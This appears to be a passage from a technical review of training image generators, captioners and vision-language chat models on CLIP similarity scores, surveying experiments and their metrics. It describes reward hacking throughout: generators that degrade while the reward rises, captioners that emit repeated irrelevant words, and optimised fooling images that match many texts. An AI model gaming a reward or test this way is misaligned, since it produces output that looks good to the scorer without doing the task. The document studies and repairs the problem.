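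A scorer's gradient can also be unreliable even when its score is accurate. In their video experiments, Lin and colleagues tested HPSv3, a preference-trained scorer, at two levels of numerical precision. The lower precision changed the score by only about 0.003 but turned the gradient by 76 degrees on average. This error would have little effect on a method that uses only the score, but a method that follows the gradient would move in a very different direction.

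### Scores and gradients on a mixed reward

Developers often add CLIP's score to other rewards, and the training method then affects whether CLIP has any influence. Lin and colleagues tested this by tuning their four-step generator on the unweighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. Their CLIPScore values are evidently plain cosine similarities, without the usual factor of 2.5.

Five of the methods used group advantages. One was a version of GRPO, and the other four applied similar advantages through different updates. ReFL and FewStepOPSD instead used the gradient of the full reward to construct a higher-scoring version of an image and trained the generator towards it. The default runs used 24 images for each of 48 prompts per iteration. The table shows CLIPScore after 400 iterations, with one run per setting. The three runs with extra weight on CLIPScore all used MeanFlowNFT, one of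 the five group-advantage methods.

| Training | Final CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.2886 |
| Group advantages, equal weights (five methods) | 0.279–0.285 |
| Group advantages, CLIPScore weighted 8:1:1 | 0.3019 |
| Group advantages, CLIPScore only | 0.3077 |
| Group advantages, CLIPScore only, 72 images per prompt | 0.3249 |
| FewStepOPSD, full reward gradient | 0.3217 |
| ReFL, full reward gradient | 0.3172 |
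| ReFL, gradient of HPSv2 only | 0.2883 |

With equal weights, all five group-advantage methods raised the total reward but lowered CLIPScore. A group advantage is a single number for the whole image, so an image with a high PickScore and a low CLIPScore can still have a positive advantage. Training then makes such images more common.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result partly to CLIPScore's small spread within groups. CLIPScore accounted for 30% of the variance of the three rewards, compared with 54% for PickScore. Spread cannot be the full explanation, because HPSv2 accounted for only 16% and still rose in all five runs. Training on PickScore probably helped raise HPSv2, since both scorers were trained on people's choices and are likely to favour the same images.

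Group advantages can raise CLIPScore when it has enough weight. With 72 images per prompt and no other reward, CLIPScore rose higher than in both runs that used the full gradient, though this used three times as many images. But HPSv2 and PickScore stopped improving in all three runs that favoured CLIPScore. When CLIPScore was the only reward, a separate aesthetic score fell by 0.64 to 0.98 from 5.36, and the accuracy of text in the images fell by 0.18 to 0.19 from 0.507. The five equal-weight runs improved on HPSv3 and ImageReward, neither of which was part of the reward, so a falling CLIPScore did not mean that the images had become worse overall.

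The full gradient raised all three rewards together because it includes a separate direction for each. ReFL with only HPSv2's gradient left CLIPScore almost unchanged, so the increase depended on including CLIP's own gradient or another that raises CLIPScore. Scores on GenEval2, a separate test of how well images follow prompts, rose from 0.363 to 0.463 with FewStepOPSD and to 0.452 with ReFL. This improvement cannot be attributed to CLIP alone, because the reward also included two preference-trained scorers. The aesthetic score and HPSv3 peaked within the first 100 iterations and then declined while the training reward kept rising, which Lin and colleagues consider consistent with the onset of reward hacking.

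Another way to give CLIPScore more influence is to standardise each reward within its group before adding them up. Chen and colleagues attribute this approach to GDPO, whose developers found that adding the rewards first can make the advantages nearly identical. Standardising separately would stop PickScore from dominating just because it varies more. But it would also scale CLIPScore differences of 0.01 or less up to the same spread as the other rewards, whether or not they reflect anything a person would notice.

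## What happens when image generators are trained on the score?

Training an image generator on raw CLIP reliably raises its CLIP score, but when CLIP is the only reward, the few checks that go beyond that score have mostly found worse images. CLIP has been more useful as a second reward. Training FLUX, a strong open image generator, on both CLIP and a preference-trained scorer kept images closer to their prompts than training on that scorer alone.

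### CLIP as the only reward

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained generators on CLIP alone, on HPS alone and on both together, using more than 10,000 prompts. Each round of training took 32 prompts and generated 12 images for each, all from the same starting noise. GRPO then compared the 12 images for each prompt and adjusted the generator at a random 60% of the denoising steps. The researchers left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their trials.

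Their CLIP-only run used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small generator from 2022, and raised its CLIP score from 0.363 to 0.421. Liang and colleagues ran similar tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer 3.5 Medium. They compared DDPO and GRPO with their own method, which turns a copy of the generator into a critic. The critic predicts an image's final score while the image is still partly noise, so training can credit each denoising step separately.

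The table shows the CLIP score after each kind of training. The first column of results comes from Xue and colleagues, and the other two come from Liang and colleagues. A dash means the method was not part of the comparison.

| Training on CLIP alone | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.363 | 0.225 | 0.228 |
| DPO | 0.367 | – | – |
| DDPO | 0.381 | 0.323 | 0.282 |
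| ReFL | 0.418 | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.421 | 0.334 | 0.301 |
| Learned critic | – | 0.343 | 0.303 |

Every method raised the score, though DPO raised it only slightly. ReFL, which follows CLIP's gradient, nearly matched GRPO. Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, which probably partly explains why their starting scores were low and left more room for improvement.

All these numbers come from the same kind of score that served as the reward. Xue and colleagues measured theirs on 1,000 test prompts, so the generator had learned something that carried over to new prompts. It may have learned to draw what a prompt describes, or to produce some feature that CLIP scores highly whatever the prompt. Distinguishing between these requires a different test, but neither study's main results include an independent test or human ratings of the CLIP-only generators.

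Kim and colleagues give some idea of what such a score can hide. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on raw scores from CLIP ViT-B/32, using 30 prompts, ten from each part of their TIA2 benchmark. They did this in two ways:

- **Supervised training.** They generated 100 images per prompt, kept the ten with the highest scores and trained the generator on those, giving more weight to higher scores. Training ran for up to 1,000 steps.
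- **Reinforcement learning.** They used DDPO with 256 new images per round, for up to 500 passes over the prompts.

Both objectives included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with BLIP-2 (another pretrained image-text model), ImageReward and PickScore.

When generators were trained too far, their images became less realistic and matched their prompts less well. Across the tuned generators, Kim and colleagues point out images that leave out an object, add one that the prompt did not mention, show the wrong number of objects or ignore the relation between them. CLIP is poor at detecting wrong numbers and relations, so a CLIP reward does little to discourage these errors. Generators tuned on the preference-trained scorers showed the same decline, but Kim and colleagues found it especially when the scorer agreed poorly with human judgement.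 CLIP agreed with people less than ImageReward or PickScore did.

They also used the reward to decide when to stop training. For the main comparisons, they chose the earliest version of the generator at which the largest number of images outscored those from the untuned generator. When CLIP was the reward, a fault that the CLIP score missed therefore could not cause training to stop.

The evidence on the CLIP-tuned generators consists of sample pictures. Human raters judged generators tuned on other rewards, but not these. The pictures show that training on CLIP can do this damage, but not how often it does so or at what score the damage begins.

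Kim and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Xue and colleagues, who do not report prompt-following or realism for their CLIP-only run. Kim and colleagues also trained on 30 prompts instead of more than 10,000, which makes it easier for a generator to learn tricks that work only on those prompts. Their pictures therefore do not prove that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had deteriorated by the time it reached 0.421. The clearest measurements of harm come from Lin and colleagues, whose CLIPScore-only runs lowered both a separate aesthetic score and the accuracy of text in images.

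### CLIP as a second reward beside HPS

Xue and colleagues used independent tests to compare rewarding HPS alone with rewarding HPS and CLIP together. The most informative was GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Neither GenEval nor PickScore was part of the reward in any of these runs.

| Generator and reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
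|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, untuned | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| SD 1.4, HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| SD 1.4, HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, untuned | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPS alone made it worse at following prompts, and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. PickScore rose despite this decline, perhaps because it favours much the same images as HPS, but the CLIP score fell. When the reward also included CLIP, GenEval reached 0.687, which is better than the untuned generator.

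During HPS-only training, FLUX's images became brighter and more detailed, but also took on an unnatural look that Xue and colleagues call "oily". In their example, which uses the prompt "A photo of cup", adding CLIP made the cup look more natural. This is surprising because CLIP's score measures how well an image matches its text. One possible reason is that CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, so an image that no longer looks like an ordinary photo may match the words "a photo" less well.

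How the two rewards are combined helps explain the effect. Xue and colleagues standardise each score within its group before adding them, as GDPO does. Suppose an image is one standard deviation above its group's average on HPS and 1.5 below it on CLIP. Training on HPS alone would make that image more likely. With both rewards, its advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training makes it less likely. Training therefore favours a more attractive image only if its match with the prompt does not drop too much. CLIP does not need to be precise to help in this way. It may be enough that its score drops when the subject of the prompt starts to disappear.

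Adding CLIP as a second reward barely changed Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score, which training on HPS alone had already raised from 0.421 to 0.521. This generator initially followed prompts poorly, and HPS, which also takes the prompt as input, may have been enough to improve it. FLUX started with a much higher score, so it had further to fall. Whether CLIP helps as a second reward therefore seems to depend on whether the first reward makes the generator follow prompts less closely.

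In the FLUX experiment, adding CLIP also weakened the push towards HPS, whose score ended at 0.343 instead of 0.372, and some of the benefit may come from this alone. A fairer comparison would stop the HPS-only run at 0.343 and measure GenEval there. CLIP would probably still show some benefit, because GenEval with CLIP ended above its starting point, but Xue and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also do not try another second reward in CLIP's place, or measure GenEval for a generator trained on CLIP alone. They give only the overall GenEval result, so it is unclear whether the gain includes counts and positions, which CLIP judges badly, or comes mainly from having the right objects.

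Human ratings are also inconclusive. Artists preferred the tuned FLUX to the original on 240 prompts, but Xue and colleagues do not say which rewards they used to tune it. They also show that different random seeds tend to give similar images after tuning. None of the four measures in the table would detect this loss of variety, since each scores one image at a time.

### A second test on FLUX

Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) come close to a replication in *AdaGRPO*. They also tuned FLUX, but with the newer HPSv3. They used three versions of GRPO, each with and without their own addition, which selects prompts of medium difficulty and compares each image with the generator's past average as well as with its group. They did six runs on HPSv3 alone and six on HPSv3 and CLIP together. The table shows the average for each set of six on 400 test prompts. UnifiedReward 2, a scorer built on a vision-language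 model, rates alignment with the prompt, coherence and style separately.

| Measure | In the reward? | Untuned | HPSv3 | HPSv3 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 13.28 | 14.88 | 14.33 |
| CLIP | Only in the last column | 0.390 | 0.377 | 0.393 |
| ImageReward | No | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| UnifiedReward 2, alignment | No | 3.255 | 3.224 | 3.257 |
| UnifiedReward 2, coherence | No | 3.655 | 3.667 | 3.630 |
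| UnifiedReward 2, style | No | 3.233 | 3.297 | 3.247 |

Prompt following showed the same pattern as in DanceGRPO. Training on HPSv3 alone lowered the CLIP score and the independent alignment rating, and adding CLIP to the reward restored both. Adding CLIP raised the alignment rating in all six matched pairs of runs, but on average only back to the level of the untuned generator, so CLIP seems mainly to have prevented a loss.

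However, coherence and style were lower with CLIP than without it in all six pairs, and coherence was always below that of the untuned generator. The differences are small but consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. They complicate the "oily" finding, because a reward that makes images look more natural in one study lowers their rated coherence in another.

Bu and colleagues also tested the runs with both rewards on UniGenBench, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of prompt. The overall score rose from 59.9 to between 61.2 and 63.3. But the score for writing text in images fell from 33.6 to between 27.3 and 30.8, the only category to get worse in every run. The comparison doesn't include runs on HPSv3 alone, so we can't attribute either the overall gain or the loss on text to CLIP.

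### CLIP in larger mixtures

Many recent projects use CLIP as one of four or more rewards, which makes its effect harder to isolate. In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned LlamaGen, which builds images piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Their reward added together the CLIP score, the HPSv2 score, an image-quality score and a realism score from a small vision-language model. They also included a KL penalty, and a version of the CLIP and HPSv2 scores rounded to three levels to discourage reward hacking.

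The CLIP reward stayed roughly flat during training, while HPSv2 and image quality rose. Yet on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, the tuned generator's CLIP score rose from 0.245 to 0.274. When the training was repeated without CLIP and HPSv2 in the reward, the score still reached 0.272, which suggests that the CLIP reward contributed little to the increase. The CLIP score probably rose anyway because the vision-language model's score also depended on whether the image matched the prompt.

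By contrast, the GenEval score rose from 0.306 to 0.324 with the full reward and fell to 0.225 when Yuan and colleagues removed CLIP and HPSv2. It also fell below its starting point when they removed the image-quality scorer (0.254) or the realism score (0.260), so the gain depended on the whole mixture, not just on CLIP and HPSv2. Because they always removed CLIP and HPSv2 together, the separate effects of the two are unknown. Even the full reward did not improve positions or the matching of colours to objects.

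Yuan and colleagues also found that the total reward kept rising after the images had started to get worse, so they used an early version of the text-to-image generator, from step 300. Their results would probably have looked worse with longer training.

Chen and colleagues offer better-replicated evidence from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They combined CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore with a fourth reward, either the accuracy of text in the image or GenEval, depending on the setting. They trained with five weightings of the rewards and three random seeds for each. The table shows the averages for ordinary training, in which each reward's weight stays constant across denoising steps. Of the metrics in the table, only CLIPScore was part of the reward.

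| Measure | Text setting, before | Text setting, after | GenEval setting, before | GenEval setting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.240 | 0.299 |
| ImageReward | 1.140 | 1.422 | 1.024 | 1.198 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.388 | 5.486 | 5.949 | 5.864 |
| HPSv3 | 12.69 | 12.74 | 9.19 | 8.02 |
| UnifiedReward 2 | 3.015 | 3.154 | 2.682 | 2.671 |

CLIPScore rose more in the GenEval setting, where three of the four independent scores fell. The two settings use different prompts and a different fourth reward, so CLIP did not necessarily cause the drop. But someone tracking only CLIPScore would have thought the GenEval runs were going better.

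In the GenEval setting, Chen and colleagues' method, ReCAST, produced the same CLIPScore as ordinary training (0.299) but a higher HPSv3 score (8.58 instead of 8.02). Images of different quality can therefore have the same CLIPScore. ReCAST's HPSv3 score was still below the untuned generator's 9.19.

A benchmark is an independent test only if the generator wasn't trained on it. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPS and GenEval with equal weights, raising its GenEval score from 0.201 to 0.924. This is far above the 0.687 that FLUX reached in DanceGRPO, but GenEval was one of the rewards here, so 0.924 is not an independent test result. When GenEval was the only reward, their generator drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS brought back fuller scenes. Liang and colleagues report that mixing rewards delays such shortcuts, but the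 shortcuts can still take over if training goes on long enough.

### Video

Xue and colleagues also tuned video generators, but not on CLIP. They tuned HunyuanVideo, which makes videos from text, on VideoAlign, a scorer built on a vision-language model. VideoAlign's ratings of visual quality and motion rose by 56% and 181%. HunyuanVideo was trained to raise these ratings, but human evaluators also preferred the tuned videos. VideoAlign also rates how well a video matches its text, but Xue and colleagues left this rating out because it was unstable.

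These results provide little evidence about whether a raw embedding reward would work for video. CLIP scores still images, and the simplest way to apply it to a video is to average its score over the frames. That average would be the same if the frames were played backwards or in random order, so it could reward a generator for showing the right subject but not for making it move correctly.

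## What happens when captioning and chat models are trained on the score?

Captioning models trained only to maximise CLIPScore learn to write strings of repeated and irrelevant words. Developers of chat models have mostly used CLIP to choose between answers that a language model had already written. This has made the chat models describe fewer objects that aren't in the image, but has slightly weakened some of their other skills.

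### Captioners trained on CLIPScore alone

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues first trained a captioning model on human captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. They then switched to reinforcement learning with CLIPScore as the reward. Their method, self-critical sequence training (SCST), makes the model write two captions for each image $I$. For the greedy caption, it picks the most probable next word each time. For the other, it uses beam search, which keeps several partial captions and looks for the most probable whole. The gradient for training is

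$$\big(R(I,\hat c_{\text{beam}})-R(I,\hat c_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\hat c_{\text{beam}}\mid I)$$

Training makes the beam-search caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one, and less probable if it scores lower. Nothing in this formula keeps the model close to its starting point.

The table shows the results for several rewards. CIDEr measures how much a caption's words and short phrases overlap with captions that people wrote for the same image. The last column comes from a retrieval test, in which CLIP uses each caption to search for its image.

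| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human captions only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

When CLIPScore was the only reward, it rose by 0.102, or about 0.04 in cosine similarity. Human captions retrieved the right image first 29.5% of the time, and the model's captions did better. But CIDEr fell by 90%. A caption for a photo of parked planes ended with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". Captions for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a man cycling past a train both ended with "motion stance ear stance". Those words describe neither picture, so they probably raise the score for many different images.

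The retrieval test is not independent of the reward. It used CLIP ViT-B/32, which Cho and colleagues also used to measure CLIPScore, and they do not name a different encoder for the reward. The result therefore shows that CLIP could match the captions to their images, but a person might not be able to. Still, words that raise the score equally for every image can't improve retrieval, so the captions must also have contained more information about their particular images.

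A separate test gave a similar result. For 1,000 images, people wrote phrases about the background, the objects and the relations between them. On average, the model's captions contained 20.8% of the words in the background phrases, up from 11.6%. However, this measure ignores word order and repetition, so a jumbled caption can do well on it.

Other researchers have found the same problem. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) trained captioners that used image features from three versions of CLIP. With CLIPScore as the only reward, CIDEr ended between 1.1 and 3.1. With ViT-B/32 features, the average caption went from 1.5 repeated words to 11.2. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model they had trained to imitate CLIP as the reward. The damage was milder, but CIDEr was still only 47.2,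 compared with 114.5 for the same captioner trained on CIDEr.

### Repairing the reward

Cho and colleagues repaired their captions by adding a grammar score. They took human captions and damaged them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then added a grammar head, a small network that takes CLIP's text vector and estimates the probability $g(c)$ that caption $c$ is grammatical. They trained it together with CLIP's text encoder, using the damaged captions as negative examples and continuing CLIP's usual image-text training. The new reward was

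$$R(I,c)=2\times\text{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c)$$

This raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. About two-thirds of the improvement in retrieval remained, but only a third of the increase in CLIPScore.

People compared this repaired version's captions for 50 images with those from two other models. They preferred the repaired version to the model trained only on human captions in 49.0% of comparisons and preferred the other in 41.8%, with the rest tied. They preferred it to the model trained on CIDEr by 51.0% to 30.8%. The repaired version did especially well on attributes such as colour, but on relations between objects it was level with the model trained only on human captions. These preferences show that a lower CIDEr score does not always mean a worse caption, since a correct detail that the human captions leave out can lower the score.

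That comparison did not include the raw-reward captions, but people rated them for *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method called DiCO. Raters compared DiCO's captions with those of other models on 1,000 COCO images, and a tie counted as half a preference for each. They preferred the raw-reward captions to DiCO's only 11.2% of the time for helpfulness and 17.9% for correctness. For the version with the grammar head, the figures were 41.3% and 36.7%.

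Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues propose Self-Cap, which uses captioners' mistakes as negative examples. They first trained captioners on versions of CLIPScore and PAC-S, a related score based on CLIP, and collected the broken captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP with these captions as extra negative examples and used the fine-tuned model as the reward for a new captioner. With ViT-B/32 features, CIDEr reached 81.4, compared with 1.1 when the reward was raw CLIPScore, and repeated words fell to 2.6 per caption.

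The collected mistakes worked much better than artificial ones. CIDEr was 81.4 with the collected mistakes alone, 41.2 with only captions the researchers had damaged themselves, and 60.4 with both. But Self-Cap did not clearly outperform the grammar head. In a comparison using image features from the same type of CLIP encoder, the two had almost the same CIDEr, 72.0 and 71.0, and the grammar-head model's captions repeated fewer words.

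Another remedy is to add CIDEr to the reward. Li and colleagues found that a mixture of 70% L-CLIPScore and 30% CIDEr prevented the collapse, and the model reached a CIDEr of 116.7. Its L-CLIPScore, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 78.0, compared with 76.3 for training on CIDEr alone and 82.3 for training on L-CLIPScore alone, so most of the possible gain in the embedding score was lost.

All these repairs need human captions, either to fine-tune the scorer or to calculate CIDEr. They don't require collecting preferences, but the reward is no longer just the score of an unchanged embedding model.

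### Ranking a chat model's answers

Multimodal chat models often hallucinate, or describe things that are not in the image. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP could help correct this. They had GPT-4 write three false versions of each of 1,000 detailed captions, one with an added object, one with a changed attribute and one with a changed relation. They kept only the 256 false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open chat model, assigned a higher probability than the original. CLIP scored the original higher in 83% of cases with added objects and in at least 59% of cases for each of the other two types of error.

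This result is encouraging but limited. LLaVA was wrong in every selected case, so CLIP could not do worse. The test does not show how often CLIP would prefer the false caption in cases that LLaVA got right.

To build the training data, the researchers had small chat models write several captions for each image. A language model then used these captions to write questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. CLIP ranked the captions, but for the questions it only helped to filter out unsuitable examples. Several filters made CLIP's scores more reliable:

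- **Images of text.** These scored higher than images of people, objects or scenes, so the researchers reduced their number.
- **Poor matches.** They removed general captions with a cosine below about 0.28.
- **Long captions.** They removed these because CLIP learned mainly from short texts.
- **Weak pairs.** They kept two captions as a pair only if the cosines differed by more than about 0.02 and the lengths were similar. They then used the pair with the largest difference for each image.

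The result was 750,000 pairs, 50,000 of which were questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on these for one pass with DPO.

LLaVA-1.5's score on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, rose from 83.5 to 89.6. HA-DPO, a competing method that used GPT-4 to build its pairs, reached 86.7. AMBER's overall score combines results on free descriptions and yes-or-no questions, and LLaVA improved on both. The share of its descriptions with at least one hallucination fell from 36.4% to 16.6%.

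Other abilities declined slightly. LLaVA's score fell from 62.0 to 59.3 on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and from 58.2 to 56.4 on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. It improved slightly on two other tests, but its average over six benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 67.9. The smallest model in the study, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, also scored higher on AMBER after training, but only because it answered the yes-or-no questions better. The share of its descriptions that contained a hallucination rose from 8.9% to 10.8%.

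The choice of scorer mattered too. The main experiments used a large CLIP model trained on carefully filtered data. When Ouali and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the 1.7B model scored 79.8 on AMBER, below its 81.4 before any DPO training. With SigLIP, it scored 85.0. The method therefore works with more than one scorer, but a weaker scorer can make the model worse.

### Combining CLIP with the model's own probabilities

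Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, let a chat model generate its own training pairs and score them partly by how probable it considers each sentence. For a sentence $s$ made of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_N$, given image $v$ and prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R(s)=\lambda\max\big(100\cos(v,s),0\big)+(1-\lambda)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(r_i\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

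The first part rewards a match with the image. The second rewards text the model is likely to write, which should discourage strings of unrelated words. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so in the formula as written, the second part could add at most 0.1, while a difference of only 0.01 in cosine would change the first part by 0.9. But the average rewards they report are around 0.5, so they must have used a different scale.

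The model writes several possible sentences, and the program continues from those with the highest and lowest rewards. When the answers are complete, the program adds up the sentence rewards in each and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest totals for DPO. After each round of training, the updated model produces new pairs and becomes the next reference model. Scoring one sentence at a time keeps the text within CLIP's 77-token limit.

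Zhou and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately, using an average over several measures of general ability and hallucination.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 66.61 | 68.08 |
| Model's own probability | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| CLIPScore | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

CLIPScore alone helped slightly and caused no collapse. The combination worked much better than either part alone. With both, the share of the 7B model's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.8% to 21.0% after three rounds and to 18.3% after five. The average description length changed little, and the model's scores on general benchmarks stayed above their starting values.

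CLIP accounts for only part of the fall in hallucinations. In a comparison run without CLIP, the 7B model itself judged which of two answers was better, and its hallucination rate still fell to 24.0%. CLIP made more difference to the 13B model, whose rate was 28.0% with the combined reward and 37.0% with self-judgement.

A later test of raw CLIP similarity was less encouraging. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) compares it with PSRD, which uses a reward model trained specifically to detect hallucinations. The next table includes CLIP-DPO's results on the same benchmark, AMBER, with the same starting model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

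| Method | Mentioned objects that are absent | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| CLIP-DPO | 3.7% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 8.7% | 41.7% | 24.4% |
| PSRD | 3.9% | 48.2% | 20.1% |

With raw CLIP similarity, fewer descriptions contained a hallucination, but a larger share of the objects mentioned were not in the image. The model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image, so it may have avoided errors partly by describing less. The test used a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the type of scorer that also gave poor results in CLIP-DPO. The difference between the two CLIP methods could therefore come from the scorer, the filters or the way each method uses the score.

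Some newer methods replace the embedding score. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) builds DPO pairs using the consistency of a model's own answers instead of an outside scorer. *CCCaption* (2026) returns to reinforcement learning for captions, but with separate rewards for how many facts about the image a caption covers and how many of its claims the image supports. A list of repeated nouns could have a high cosine similarity to the image, but the repetition would not cover more facts.

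### Why did ranking do less damage?

One likely reason is that the chat models wrote fluent candidates. If neither of two answers ends in "motion stance ear stance", CLIP cannot select such an ending, however highly it would score. DPO also measures changes against a reference model, and CLIP-DPO's filters removed many pairs that CLIP was likely to misjudge. The chat models were much larger than the captioners and had learned to write from far more text. Because these differences occurred together, comparing the two kinds of experiment cannot show which mattered most.

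Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained the same captioner on the same CLIPScore using DiCO, SCST and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. DiCO has the captioner write five captions for an image, then raises the probability of the one with the highest CLIPScore relative to the other four, giving more weight to those that scored much lower. Like DPO, it measures changes in probability against the reference model. A classifier judged whether the captions were grammatical. A dash means the researchers report no result.

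| Training on CLIPScore | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 126.6 | 0.758 | 27.7% | – |
| PPO | 2.3 | 0.732 | 19.5% | – |
| SCST | 1.1 | 0.865 | 43.3% | 2.6% |
| DiCO | 82.6 | 0.837 | 46.5% | 95.4% |

DiCO achieved about three-quarters of SCST's increase in CLIPScore while keeping nearly all its captions grammatical. It also did better at retrieval despite its lower CLIPScore. Part of SCST's extra score may therefore have come from words that raise it for many images and so would not help CLIP find the right image.

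DiCO's captioner writes new candidates at each training step, so they do not have to be fixed in advance. But DiCO differs from SCST both in ranking captions and in using a reference model, so comparing the two methods does not separate these effects. The reference model probably matters, because CIDEr stayed above 100 but CLIPScore rose less when the researchers strengthened its influence, while weakening it raised CLIPScore further and lowered CIDEr.

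PPO might have helped to separate the effects if it had raised its reward, CLIPScore, because its objective as described includes a KL penalty but no ranking. However, CLIPScore ended lower than it started, so the run is weak evidence about what happens when reinforcement learning succeeds under such a penalty.

No controlled comparison found so far settles whether ranking itself protects the captions. One way to test this would be to add DiCO's reference term to SCST and compare the two models' captions when both have moved equally far from the reference model.

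## How can an output match the embedding without matching the content?

An image can score highly with CLIP without showing what the prompt describes in at least four ways. It may contain an abstract pattern that means nothing to a person, the written name of an object, the right objects in the wrong arrangement, or a texture that a viewer would overlook. Tests on the encoders have shown that all four can produce high scores. The evidence from generators trained on raw CLIP is more limited, and many of the clearest cases come from generators trained on other rewards.

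| Source of the high score | Tests on encoders | Generators trained on raw CLIP | Generators trained on other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern | Shown | Not established | Not established |
| Written words | Shown | Not established | Shown |
| Right objects, wrong relation | Shown | Probable | Probable |
| Fine texture | Shown | Possible | Probable |

### Why real pairs score only about 0.3

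A well-matched image and caption have a cosine of about 0.3, although the scale goes up to 1. One reason is that contrastive training only needs the right caption to beat the wrong ones. Another is the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of the shared space. One measure of the gap, which *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) sets out, is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

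$$\text{gap}=\left\lVert\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\right\rVert$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th image and the $i$-th text, each of length one.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. According to *Mind the Gap*, the gap exists before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the gap. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* found that a gap appears even when training starts without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the causes that earlier work had proposed, still found a gap after training, and concluded that contrastive training itself produces it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the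 mechanism as still unexplained.

Most of the gap between image and text vectors is an offset between their averages. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that this offset does not explain the whole gap, because each set of vectors also carries information specific to images or to text.

The gap does little harm when CLIP ranks real pictures, since it lowers all their scores by roughly the same amount. *Mind the Gap* found that widening it can improve CLIP's accuracy on some tasks. But when CLIP's score is the reward, training pushes the generator towards the highest score it can reach, whether or not any real picture scores that high. Real pairs almost never score much above 0.4, so an image that does would outscore nearly every genuine match.

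The geometry also allows one image to match many texts, because the text vectors lie fairly close together. Suppose that ten text vectors all have a cosine of 0.4 with each other. A vector pointing in their average direction then has the following cosine with every one of them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{10+90\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 0.68$$

An image with that vector would score more than twice as high as a real match for ten texts at once. The calculation does not show that such an image exists, since the image encoder might never produce that vector.

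### One image that matches many texts

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for images of this kind. A CLIPMasterPrint is a fooling image that scores highly for many texts at once. For target texts $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the search looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\min_{k}\;s(x,c_k)$$

where $s(x,c_k)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and text $c_k$. At each step the program finds the text with the lowest score and changes the image to raise that score. Maximising the average instead could produce an image that matches a few texts very well and the rest badly.

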